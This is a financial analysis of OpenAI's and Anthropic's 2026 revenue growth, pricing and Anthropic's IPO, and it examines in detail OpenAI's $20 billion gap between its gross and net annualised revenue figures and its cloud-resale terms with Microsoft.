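### Slower growth and a record listing

Anthropic's growth slowed just before it went public. Revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter and by about 47% in the third. Growth rates usually fall as a company gets larger, but the increase in dollars also shrank, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so the two companies grew at about the same rate that quarter.

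Lower prices explain a little of the slowdown. Anthropic said that cheaper new models and contract discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, and with the same amount of use, revenue would have grown by about 52%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) suggested other causes: users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, there were problems with how its Fable model retained customers' data, and OpenAI's Astra model was impressive. Some people also claim that businesses use less AI in the summer.

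The first half of 2026 may have been the exception. Anthropic's 2025 accounts imply that sales rose about 45%, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter to about $2.0 billion in the fourth, which is close to the growth rate in the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's costs rose as its growth slowed. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on buying computing power at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. Excluding share-based pay and charges for matching employees' charitable donations, it still made a profit, but its margin fell from 19% to 15%.

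Investors bought the shares anyway. On 17 November Anthropic offered 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The next day it set the price at $83 and raised more than $81.3 billion, which implies that it sold about 980 million shares. The IPO was the largest ever by initial proceeds, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June, and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). That was less than the $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion Tully had mentioned in October, but more than the $1.25 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was then raising money.

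Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. They opened at $111.50 and fell to around $95 by the afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). On 4 December they were at about $120, 45% above the IPO price. Forlini thought this could be a good sign for OpenAI's own listing if OpenAI fixed its problems.

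## July to September 2026: what businesses bought and why spending rose

OpenAI's business revenue doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, Sarah Friar said in an interview on 10 November, according to Eastmoney. She credited coding, cybersecurity products and Dots, which are always-on AI agents. At a staff meeting on 29 July, she and OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, had instead attributed the company's faster growth to the GPT-5.6 models, ChatGPT Work and Codex, Quartz reported.

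The July list fits the timing better, because some of OpenAI's newest products came out too late to add much to the quarter's sales.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| 9 July | Released GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work |
| 30 July | Cut the prices of the two smaller GPT-5.6 models |
| 21 August | Cut the price of the largest, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| 29 September | Launched Dots |

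OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from around $33 billion to almost $50 billion during the quarter, and about 40% of that rise came in July. Annualised revenue from businesses rose by 32% that month, largely because of big companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026). This is almost certainly the same revenue figure that The Next Web applies to "business customers", since a 32% rise in the number of customers would have meant nearly 500,000 new businesses in a month.

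### GPT-5.6 and the API

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. Sol is the most capable, Terra launched at half Sol's price, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. Customers can use them through the API or inside ChatGPT Work and Codex.

Customers can save money by splitting a task between models. In one example from OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), Sol plans a change to a program, and Luna then writes the code and runs the tests. Customers can also use Fast mode, which runs Sol up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

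吕 links OpenAI's faster growth to Sol and ChatGPT Work. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes it more broadly to demand for recent models and enterprise products. OpenAI has not published what share of the revenue came from GPT-5.6.

Demand for image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions, and for other recent models also raised API revenue, according to reporting by The Information cited in JRJ's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which gives no figures for this increase. The buyers are developers and companies that want to generate pictures in their own products. A furniture shop, for example, might show each sofa in several rooms. OpenAI charges for API models by the token or by another measure that depends on the type of model, according to its price page *GPT-5.6 Sol*.

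GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Sol and much more expensive. It costs $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million generated, as KNTS reports in *GPT-6 Astra brings faster computer use and searchable context to ChatGPT*. OpenAI released it on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That left four weeks of the quarter, and at first only selected customers could use it.

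### ChatGPT Work and Codex

An employee might ask ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, to explain why a department overspent last month. The agent can work for hours and repeat the job every month without a new request. The employee decides what it may open and which actions need approval.

ChatGPT Work has no separate price. It follows the same rules as Codex, so a longer task uses more of a plan's allowance. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), administrators at large customers can set spending limits for the whole organisation, a group or one person, and ask staff to justify requests for more credits.

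OpenAI offered ChatGPT Work first to Pro, Enterprise and education customers, and to Plus and Business customers a few days later. Pro and Plus are plans for individuals, so some of the money ChatGPT Work brings in is probably consumer revenue. OpenAI's evidence of use at the launch was mainly success stories. In one, Zapier, which makes software for automating office tasks, used ChatGPT Work to review thousands of sales leads a month and found more than $1 million in potential sales.

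The evidence for Codex is better. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users on 9 July, up from 3 million in April, and more than 1 million of them used it for work other than software development. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that Codex produced 64% of the tokens that enterprise customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT in June. Since February, the number of enterprise employees using Codex each week had grown fivefold among engineers, 26-fold in marketing and 108-fold in legal departments. The legal figure must have started from a very small base, since Codex began as a tool for programmers.

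The 64% figure measures how much text Codex produced, so people may well have used ChatGPT more often than Codex. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) points out that agents usually generate more text because their tasks are longer. Some of Codex's text also brought in no extra money because it fell within the allowance customers had already paid for.

Codex won some work from Anthropic's Claude Code. Taylor told staff that some heavy users of Claude Code had "ended up with a very high bill, and started looking for an alternative". He had a reason to encourage his staff, but according to JRJ, the *Wall Street Journal* cited third-party data suggesting that OpenAI gained customers who wanted something cheaper than Claude.

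### Cybersecurity products and Dots

OpenAI sells its cybersecurity products to organisations as Daybreak, a package of AI models, security software and services from partner companies. The models can search large codebases for flaws and help investigate them. The customer's security staff still have to decide which flaws are real, test the fixes and install them.

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* describes Daybreak without giving its price or number of customers, so its contribution to revenue is impossible to estimate. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that Daybreak customers were the first to get the model. This early access may have been a reason to join.

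Dots are personal agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Each has its own computer in the cloud, so it can keep working when its user is offline. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026) explains that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and be reached through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack or Microsoft Teams. OpenAI also offers organisations specialised dots for particular jobs.

At first, only people on the Pro and Business Premium plans could use Dots (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users*). An employer with ordinary Business seats therefore had to pay about five times as much per person to get them. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to Plus and ordinary Business seats, and turned them on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

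Dots were on sale for only the last two days of the third quarter, so they can account for almost none of its revenue. Friar may have been describing in November what was driving growth by then.

### Why OpenAI cut its prices

Friar told shareholders on 14 August that enterprise customers had moved "from tokenmaxxing to focusing on cost per unit of intelligence", The Next Web reported. Tokenmaxxing meant letting employees use as much AI as they liked without showing results.

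Intelligence has no agreed unit, but a customer can measure what a finished task costs. The cost depends on the price per token and the number of tokens the task takes. If a model generates 2 million tokens for a coding task at $30 per million, the customer pays $60 for them. The bill drops to $30 if the price halves, or if a better model needs half as many tokens.

OpenAI was working on both. Friar said its newest model, presumably GPT-5.6 Sol, was 54% more efficient at agentic coding, in which a model carries out a programming task over many steps by itself. This could mean that Sol needs 54% fewer tokens, so a task that used to cost $100 costs $46 at the same price per token, or that it does 54% more work with the same number of tokens, so the task costs about $65. Either way, the customer saves a lot, and OpenAI's revenue falls unless the customer finds more work for the model.

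OpenAI began cutting prices on 30 July, by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra. Three weeks later it cut Sol's price by 20% for tokens sent and 33% for tokens generated. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the Sol cut as promotional pricing that would last until at least 21 November. By October OpenAI was selling a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, for half of GPT-5.6 Sol's reduced price.

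Subscription fees stayed the same, but workplace customers still benefited, because tasks on Terra and Luna now used fewer credits.

OpenAI presented the July price cuts as savings passed on to customers. Sol had rewritten some of the software that runs OpenAI's models, which helped cut the cost of serving Sol by 20%. OpenAI gave no such figure for Luna, whose price fell much further.

Competition was probably at least as important. Customers had become much more interested in price, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Chinese developers were offering cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which it said beat OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models on some tests. When shareholders asked about Chinese models, Greg Brockman replied that people were wrong to think open source was cheaper.

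### How much use must grow after a price cut

Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on the API and OpenAI halves the price. If the company's use stays the same, its bill drops to $50,000. If its use grows by 80%, it pays $90,000. OpenAI earns more from the company only if use more than doubles, and use has to quadruple for that revenue to double.

If the price falls by a fraction *c*, use must rise to 1 ÷ (1 − *c*) times its old level to keep revenue the same. The table applies this formula to a job in which the model reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million. The prices come from *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, and exclude the discount for text that a customer sends repeatedly.

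| GPT-5.6 model | Old price per million tokens (sent / generated) | New price | Old cost of the job | New cost | Extra use needed to keep revenue level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 | $80 | $60 | 33% |
| Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | $40 | $32 | 25% |
| Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $16 | $3.20 | 400% |

Luna's use had to grow fivefold to bring in the same revenue. That is possible for a cheap model, because customers may give it work they would not have paid for before. A retailer that had a model read one in ten customer reviews might now have it read every one. But Luna also became more attractive to customers who had been paying for Sol, because the same job now cost about a twentieth as much on Luna as on Sol, down from a fifth.

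Higher use also costs OpenAI money. If running the $100,000 customer's work costs $40,000 in computing, OpenAI has $60,000 left for everything else. If OpenAI then halves its price and the customer doubles its use, revenue stays at $100,000, but computing costs rise to $80,000 and $20,000 is left. If OpenAI also makes its models 20% cheaper to run, computing costs $64,000 and $36,000 is left, still well below the original $60,000.

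The average price that customers paid may have fallen less than these cuts suggest, because some customers moved to GPT-6 Astra. The job in the table costs $150 on Astra. A customer that ran three such jobs on Sol paid $240 before the August cut. After the cut, running two on Sol and one on Astra cost $270, although neither model's price had risen. OpenAI does not publish how its sales divide among models, so outsiders cannot calculate the average.

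### Better models, lower prices, more customers or more use

The jump in July probably came from the release of GPT-5.6 and the ChatGPT Work agent. Lower prices cannot explain it, because the first cuts came three weeks later, on July 30. OpenAI released the model and the agent on the same day, so it is unclear from the revenue figures which one customers were paying for. The causes are even harder to separate in August and September, when new models, price cuts and growth in Codex users overlapped.

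On 13 August, OpenAI (2026) said that its products reached more than two million businesses, twice as many as a year earlier. Doubling in a year at a steady rate means growing about 19% a quarter. If the number of customers grew by 19% in the third quarter and business revenue doubled, the average customer spent about 68% more than in the second quarter.

The number of customers may have doubled faster, since OpenAI announced its first million only in November 2025. If it took nine months, the number grew by about 26% a quarter, and average spending must still have risen by nearly 60%. The new count may also be broader than the old one. The first million were organisations that actively paid OpenAI for business use, while the August announcement refers only to businesses that its products "reach".

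Data from Ramp also suggest that new customers contributed little to the rise in spending. The share of businesses on Ramp that paid OpenAI rose by less than two percentage points from May to October. Friar said that sales to small and medium-sized businesses grew faster than in any of the previous six quarters, but most of the money comes from a few large customers.

Heavier use by existing customers was therefore probably the main cause, and OpenAI's usage data from before the quarter show how this could happen. Each month, OpenAI ranks its enterprise customers by the tokens they generate per active user. In January, the top tenth generated 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as customers in the middle of the ranking, and by June the ratio was 8.3. In 2025, by contrast, workplace use of ChatGPT had grown mainly because employers bought more seats.

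*How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a working paper that OpenAI published in August, comes closest to separating growth from new customers and growth from existing ones. It charts the tokens that companies with ChatGPT Enterprise generated each month, grouped by the quarter in which the companies joined. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question* that OpenAI found both new and existing customers contributed to the growth. But the chart stops in March 2026, three months before the July-to-September quarter began.

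Token counts are also an unreliable guide to revenue. The chart is almost flat from October to December 2025, even though the business shares reported for those months imply that OpenAI's business revenue about doubled. The chart leaves out API customers, which may explain part of the difference. Businesses may also have bought seats before their staff used them much.

The paper does not settle whether heavy use benefits customers. Companies with higher revenue per employee did not use noticeably more AI per employee once the researchers had accounted for other differences. But the revenue figures date from before the companies adopted ChatGPT, so they cannot show how it affected sales. Forlini notes that OpenAI employs three of the paper's five authors and paid the other two, who are academics. Customers now asking what they get for their money have little independent evidence.

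### A new head of sales

Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, left during this growth. OpenAI had appointed her on 9 December 2025, when she was running Slack, the workplace messaging company (OpenAI, 2025). On 13 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Dali Rajic would replace her. Dresser wrote on LinkedIn that leaving was her own "difficult decision".

According to Axios, Dresser had been doing her own job while also filling in for Brad Lightcap, whom OpenAI had moved out of the chief operating officer role, and Fidji Simo, another senior executive, who was on medical leave. Simo left the company in July, and Lightcap left the same week OpenAI announced Dresser's departure. Brockman was taking more direct control of the business and bringing in his own leaders.

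Rajic came from Wiz, a cybersecurity company that Google had recently bought, where he was president and chief operating officer. He had also run sales at AppDynamics, which makes software for monitoring other software. Brockman said Rajic would turn what OpenAI had learned under Dresser into "repeatable execution", which probably means a sales team that can win and expand large accounts the same way each time. OpenAI also hired an outside firm, RPT Partners, to help build the team.

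Forlini adds that Rajic was to help businesses measure what they gained from AI, which Friar's cost-conscious customers were now asking about. Rajic can't have contributed much to the third quarter's growth, because business revenue had already jumped in July and large companies often take months to agree on a contract. Most of the quarter's new sales probably began under Dresser.

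## October 2026: a $20 billion correction and sales through cloud partners

On 29 September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later the *Financial Times*, citing documents OpenAI had given investors, reported that it was close to $50 billion. The figures differed because the higher one included money that customers had paid to companies reselling OpenAI's models, not because OpenAI's sales had fallen.

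### From $70 billion to $50 billion

The first report relied on unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's finances, who also said that sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. Other outlets published similar figures, including $68 billion from CNBC, according to Hürriyet Daily News. OpenAI seemed to have caught up with Anthropic, whose annualised revenue had passed $65 billion in July.

The *Financial Times* published its report on 8 October. According to KSL, a person familiar with the matter confirmed the lower figure to Reuters that day and said OpenAI had earlier indicated to investors, at a separate event, that its September run rate was approaching $70 billion. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) also attributes the higher figure to the company.

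Other accounts are less clear about who produced the figure. Mills wrote on 8 October that it came from information shared with investors, who wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's. 鲍 wrote in *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that the investors converted OpenAI's figures themselves.

OpenAI did not explain the difference publicly. It declined to comment, according to 鲍, and did not respond to Reuters. Unnamed people told Reuters, CNBC and Axios much the same thing, that the $70 billion counted partners' sales gross, as Anthropic does. They may have been the same person, or several people close to OpenAI, so the agreement between the three outlets is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

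The new documents also lowered the figure for OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of July to about $30 billion, 鲍 reports. Press reports in August had put it at more than $40 billion. Annualised revenue grew by 77% during the third quarter, and the business part of it by 107%, the documents showed, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). Growth of 77% to reach $50 billion means that OpenAI started the quarter at about $28 billion. 鲍 describes both growth rates as year-on-year, which cannot be right, because OpenAI's annualised revenue was only about $21 billion at the end of 2025.

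The rise from $28 billion to $30 billion in these figures is only about 7%, but Benzinga reported Greg Brockman as saying that the run rate jumped by more than 20% in July. Brockman may have been using the gross measure. If the documents are right, most of the quarter's growth came in August and September, and GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work took longer to bring in money than the August reports suggested.

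The lower figures also fit the roughly $10 billion that OpenAI booked for the quarter. If annualised revenue was $30 billion in July, $40 billion in August and $50 billion in September, it averaged $40 billion, or $10 billion a quarter. A rise from $40 billion to $70 billion would have produced almost $14 billion for the quarter.

### Which shares fell

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 1.25% on 8 October, its worst day since mid-August. The broader S&P 500 fell 0.47%, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average rose slightly, according to 凤凰网's *AI股集体下跌，纳指跌1.25%；油价和收益率施压* (2026). The largest falls were among companies that build, equip or rent out data centres. The figures below come from Wheatley, except those for Applied Optoelectronics and Coherent, which come from 鲍.

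| Company | What it supplies | Fall on 8 October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied Optoelectronics | Optical parts that connect computers | 13% |
| Coherent | Optical parts that connect computers | 9.6% |
| CoreWeave | Rented computing power | 8% |
| Oracle | Rented computing power, including to OpenAI | 5.5% |
| Intel | Chips | 5.3% |
| Super Micro Computer | Servers | Almost 5% |
| AMD and Broadcom | Chips | About 4% each |
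| Nvidia | AI chips | 2.9% |

Nvidia had one of the smaller percentage falls but lost more than $168 billion in market value, JRJ reported. That is over eight times the $20 billion taken off OpenAI's annualised revenue.

Suppliers were vulnerable because OpenAI and its competitors have to pay for data centres from revenue or investors' money. A lower revenue figure made it less certain that customer demand would support all the planned spending. 鲍 notes that falling token prices had already made this worse. Investors had expected growth in use to make up for lower prices, but that growth appeared to have brought in less money than they thought.

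OpenAI was only part of the reason for the fall. The Nasdaq had opened lower before the *Financial Times* published its report, although Wheatley says the decline then accelerated. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 345 Points as OpenAI Revenue Woes Weigh on Tech Stocks* also attributes the fall to rising oil prices. Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose about 4% to more than $104 a barrel after President Trump said he did not want a deal to end the war with Iran.

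Interest rates are a weaker explanation for that day's fall. Yields on long-term American government bonds had reached 24-year highs that week, which tends to hurt the shares of fast-growing companies. But 凤凰网 reports that yields fell on 8 October. The Dow's small rise also suggests that investors were selling AI companies in particular. Some of the alarm had passed by the next day, when American technology futures (contracts on future share prices) rebounded, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026).

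### What happens to the money from an Azure sale

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to users of Azure, its cloud service. For example, a bank that already runs its software on Azure and uses an OpenAI model there pays Microsoft, not OpenAI. Microsoft used to give OpenAI a share of that money, but stopped after the two companies changed their contract on 27 April 2026.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes this as an exchange. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, and in return it keeps what it earns from reselling them. OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP* sets out the other main terms:

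- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider.
- Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner. New products appear first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to.
- Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products is no longer exclusive, so other companies can now have one too.

OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, which Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) puts at 20%. The April agreement capped these payments at $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion of revenue at that rate. PPC Land's *microsoft and openai rewrite the deal what actually changed* points out that the cap makes OpenAI's costs more predictable and limits how much Microsoft can gain from OpenAI's growth.

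The payments also no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. Under the old contract, they could have ended if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business, notes that this clause was removed.

The table shows how $100 of model use is accounted for under the new terms, assuming that Microsoft books the full price of what it sells on Azure and that OpenAI owes Microsoft nothing on sales for which OpenAI isn't paid.

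| | The bank buys from OpenAI | The bank buys on Azure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bank pays | $100 to OpenAI | $100 to Microsoft |
| Microsoft passes on to OpenAI | – | $0 |
| OpenAI counts as revenue, net | $100 | $0 |
| OpenAI counts as revenue, gross | $100 | $100 |
| OpenAI then pays Microsoft | $20 | $0 |
| OpenAI has left, before its costs | $80 | $0 |

Gross counting would therefore add $100 to OpenAI's revenue for an Azure sale that apparently brings it no money.

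OpenAI has not published a breakdown of the $20 billion, so how much comes from each cloud company is unclear. The person who spoke to CNBC mentioned partnerships with companies like Nvidia, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so the $20 billion may include deals other than ordinary resale through a cloud service.

### A difference of method or a misleading figure

People close to the matter said the correction reflected a difference in accounting method. Mills describes the $70 billion figure as an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue to match Anthropic's method. American accounting rules allow both methods, so by this account nobody overstated OpenAI's sales. Investors received two measures of the same business, and the press reported the larger one without its explanation.

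Several facts support this reading. Axios reported in September that business sales had more than doubled since July, which is close to the 107% growth in the investor documents. OpenAI's booked revenue for the quarter later matched the lower figure. According to Wheatley, OpenAI itself gave that figure to prospective investors in a presentation, so anyone considering an investment at that point could have seen it before investing.

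The case that investors were misled starts with a *Financial Times* report. According to Hürriyet Daily News's summary, it said annualised revenue was about $20 billion lower than investors "had been led to believe". OpenAI had a reason to prefer the higher figure because it was negotiating to raise money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion and had confidentially submitted its IPO papers in June. That valuation is 28 times annual revenue of $50 billion, compared with 20 times revenue of $70 billion.

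The $70 billion figure stood for nine days without a public correction, and if the August figure of $40 billion was also gross, the public had the wrong impression for about two months. Benzinga's report in August described $40 billion as roughly double OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. Based on the figures in the documents, the increase by the end of July was only about 40%. As a private company, OpenAI had no duty to publish regular results, but the share prices of listed companies such as Nvidia and Oracle depended partly on what investors believed about OpenAI's sales.

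The two companies' gross revenue figures are also less comparable than they seem. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of the revenue it earns through them, and those sales made up half its revenue in 2025, according to a Reuters analysis cited by KSL. Removing the partners' cut would have lowered Anthropic's 2025 revenue by about 8%, whereas moving from the gross to the net figure lowered OpenAI's by 29%.

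An ordinary reseller's fee cannot explain a $20 billion gap. If OpenAI's partners also kept 16%, they would have needed sales of $125 billion a year to keep that much, and OpenAI's gross figure was only $70 billion. Either the partners kept far more of each sale, as Microsoft now does on Azure, or OpenAI left out money it received. The second explanation fits poorly with booked revenue, which should include that money but was only about $10 billion for the quarter.

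OpenAI therefore probably never received most of the extra $20 billion. The $70 billion may have been a fair estimate of what customers were spending on OpenAI's models, which is useful for comparing demand, but it was a poor guide to how much money OpenAI had for staff, computing and debts. By the same reasoning, a dollar of gross revenue was worth about 92 cents to Anthropic and 71 cents to OpenAI.

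The difference in method explains the gap better than the idea that OpenAI invented sales. Whether OpenAI misled its investors depends on what it told them at the earlier event. If the presentation said that the figure included partners' sales, investors could interpret it correctly and only the public was misled. The complaint is much stronger if the presentation simply called the figure annualised revenue. Neither Reuters nor Axios describes how OpenAI labelled it.

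### Selling through other clouds

Until April, Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models kept OpenAI from partnering with other cloud providers. Sarah Friar came to appreciate the potential of such partnerships from Anthropic's success. Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive* reports that the chief executive of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had already said customers were asking about OpenAI's products more and more often. When the new terms with Microsoft came out, Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, announced that its products and services would be "available across all clouds", according to w.media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms on cloud access*.

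In late 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal when OpenAI bought computing power, but the restriction on where OpenAI could sell its models remained. OpenAI then made a deal with AWS, and Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the AWS deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft. The April agreement removed the restriction by allowing OpenAI to sell through any cloud.

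Amazon is the clearest example so far of a new reseller. By late August it was offering GPT-5.6 Sol through Bedrock, which also sells Claude. The Reuters story carried by KSL suggests that Google Cloud also sells OpenAI's models, but gives no terms or starting date. Microsoft normally gets new products first, so companies on other clouds may still have to wait for them.

OpenAI has not disclosed how much Amazon keeps from each sale. If Amazon takes 16%, as Anthropic's partners do on average, OpenAI receives $84 when a customer spends $100 on Bedrock. If Microsoft's 20% share applies to that $84, OpenAI pays Microsoft $16.80 and has $67.20 left before its own costs. That is less than the $80 it would have left from a direct sale, but much more than it appears to get from Azure.

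The effect on OpenAI's net revenue will depend on where Bedrock customers come from. A company that starts using OpenAI's models because they are available on Bedrock adds $84 for every $100 it spends. One that moves the same work from Azure adds just as much, even though its total spending on OpenAI's models has not changed. If a company switches to Bedrock from buying directly from OpenAI, OpenAI's net revenue from each $100 of spending falls from $100 to $84. OpenAI could still earn more from that company if Bedrock's convenience led it to increase its use by about a fifth.

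Most of any gain is likely to come after 2026. OpenAI has been free to sell through all clouds only since the end of April, and large companies often take months to approve a new AI model, test it and move work onto it. Amazon's stake in Anthropic also gives it a reason to keep promoting Claude, though its planned investment in OpenAI would give it a similar reason to promote OpenAI's models.

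## August to November 2026: is more than half of revenue from businesses?

OpenAI's executives described the split between business and consumer revenue three times between August and November 2026, and their descriptions do not quite match.

| Date | Speaker and setting | Claim | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 August | Sarah Friar, at a shareholder meeting | Business revenue has passed consumer revenue | The Next Web |
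| 4 November | Greg Brockman, at a *Wall Street Journal* conference | Businesses bring in "the bulk" of revenue | Kitson |
| 10 November | Friar, in an interview | Businesses and consumers bring in half each | Eastmoney |

The most recent claim is the weakest, even though business revenue should have been well ahead by November if it was already ahead in August and then grew faster than consumer revenue. In these reports, neither Friar nor Brockman said whether the split was of booked or annualised revenue, or whether it counted partners' sales gross or net.

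The Next Web based its account of the August meeting on information from a person who was there. 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report, adds that Friar told shareholders most of OpenAI's revenue now came from business customers. Brockman made much the same claim nearly three months later.

Neither Kitson nor 吕 quotes Brockman directly on the split. Kitson's phrase "the bulk" suggests a large majority, while 吕 reports him as saying that businesses supplied more than half of total revenue, which would be true even at 51%.

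Friar gave her November interview on the day OpenAI discussed its third-quarter results on a call with investors, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic began presenting its IPO to investors the same day. OpenAI was also raising money, so Friar had good reason to make business sales sound as large as possible. Her more modest "half" is therefore fairly believable.

### What grew by 20% in July

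Reports of the August meeting agree that business revenue rose by 32% from June to July, but differ on whether consumer revenue or OpenAI's total revenue rose by 20%. 凤凰网, citing a presentation that CNBC saw, says it was consumer revenue, while The Next Web says it was total revenue.

The 20% figure was almost certainly for total revenue, not consumer revenue. 杨's *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%* cites another CNBC report, in which Friar told a Goldman Sachs conference that OpenAI's overall annualised revenue grew by 20% from June to July and its business revenue by 32%. Benzinga reported that Brockman also gave a figure of more than 20% for the whole company. If consumer revenue had grown by 20% and business revenue by 32%, the total would have grown by about 25%.

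Consumer revenue must then have grown by less than 20%, because total growth is a weighted average of business and consumer growth. Suppose OpenAI earned $100 in June and $120 in July. If businesses paid half of July's revenue, or $60, they paid about $45 in June. Consumer revenue would have risen from about $55 to $60, or about 10%.

If businesses had paid only $40 of the $100 in June, they would have paid $53 in July, or 44% of the total. Business revenue could have overtaken consumer revenue in July only if its share in June was at least 45%. That is possible, since Dresser had put the share at more than 40% in April.

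### The third-quarter calculation

OpenAI has not published its business revenue in dollars for any quarter of 2026, but four reported figures are enough for an estimate. Total revenue was about $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third, according to ifeng. Eastmoney reported that Friar said business revenue doubled between the two quarters and consumer revenue grew by 20%. The shares below are calculated from these figures and do not come from OpenAI.

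Let *B* be business revenue and *C* consumer revenue in the second quarter, in billions of dollars. Then:

- *B* + *C* = 6.7
- 2*B* + 1.2*C* = 10

Multiplying the first equation by 1.2 gives 1.2*B* + 1.2*C* = 8.04. Subtracting that from the second leaves 0.8*B* = 1.96, so *B* is 2.45. Business revenue therefore rose from $2.45 billion to $4.9 billion, and its share of the total rose from 37% to 49%. Consumer revenue rose from $4.25 billion to $5.1 billion.

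This closely matches Friar's "half each". It doesn't support "more than half", but the result is too sensitive to rounding to rule that out. In the table, the two totals and the doubling of business revenue are fixed, and only the growth rate of consumer revenue varies.

| Consumer growth | Business revenue, second quarter | Business revenue, third quarter | Business share, third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
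| 15% | $2.70 billion | $5.40 billion | 54% |
| 18% | $2.55 billion | $5.11 billion | 51% |
| 20% | $2.45 billion | $4.90 billion | 49% |
| 22% | $2.34 billion | $4.68 billion | 47% |
| 25% | $2.17 billion | $4.33 billion | 43% |

Each extra percentage point of consumer growth lowers the business share by about one point. The business share is exactly half if consumer revenue grows by 19%, which most people would round to 20% in an interview. The totals are also rounded, so if third-quarter revenue was actually $10.05 billion, the business share would be 50% with no other change.

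### Why the second-quarter share looks too low

By the same calculation, the business share was 37% in the second quarter, although Dresser had said it was more than 40% in the first. Business revenue would have risen only about 7%, from about $2.3 billion in the first quarter, based on her figure, to $2.45 billion in the second. Consumer revenue would have grown by 24% over the same period, when SiliconANGLE was describing ChatGPT's growth as stalled.

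In late April, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI part of its revenue from Azure sales. If OpenAI had counted that money as business revenue, losing it would have lowered the business share of revenue even while direct sales to businesses were growing. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much it was receiving, so outsiders can't tell whether this explains the drop.

A simpler explanation is that "doubled" was a round figure. Suppose businesses supplied 40% of second-quarter revenue, or $2.68 billion, and consumers the other $4.02 billion. If consumer revenue then grew by 20%, to $4.82 billion, businesses would have supplied the remaining $5.18 billion of the third quarter's $10 billion. That would be 52% of the total, and 93% more than businesses supplied in the second quarter.

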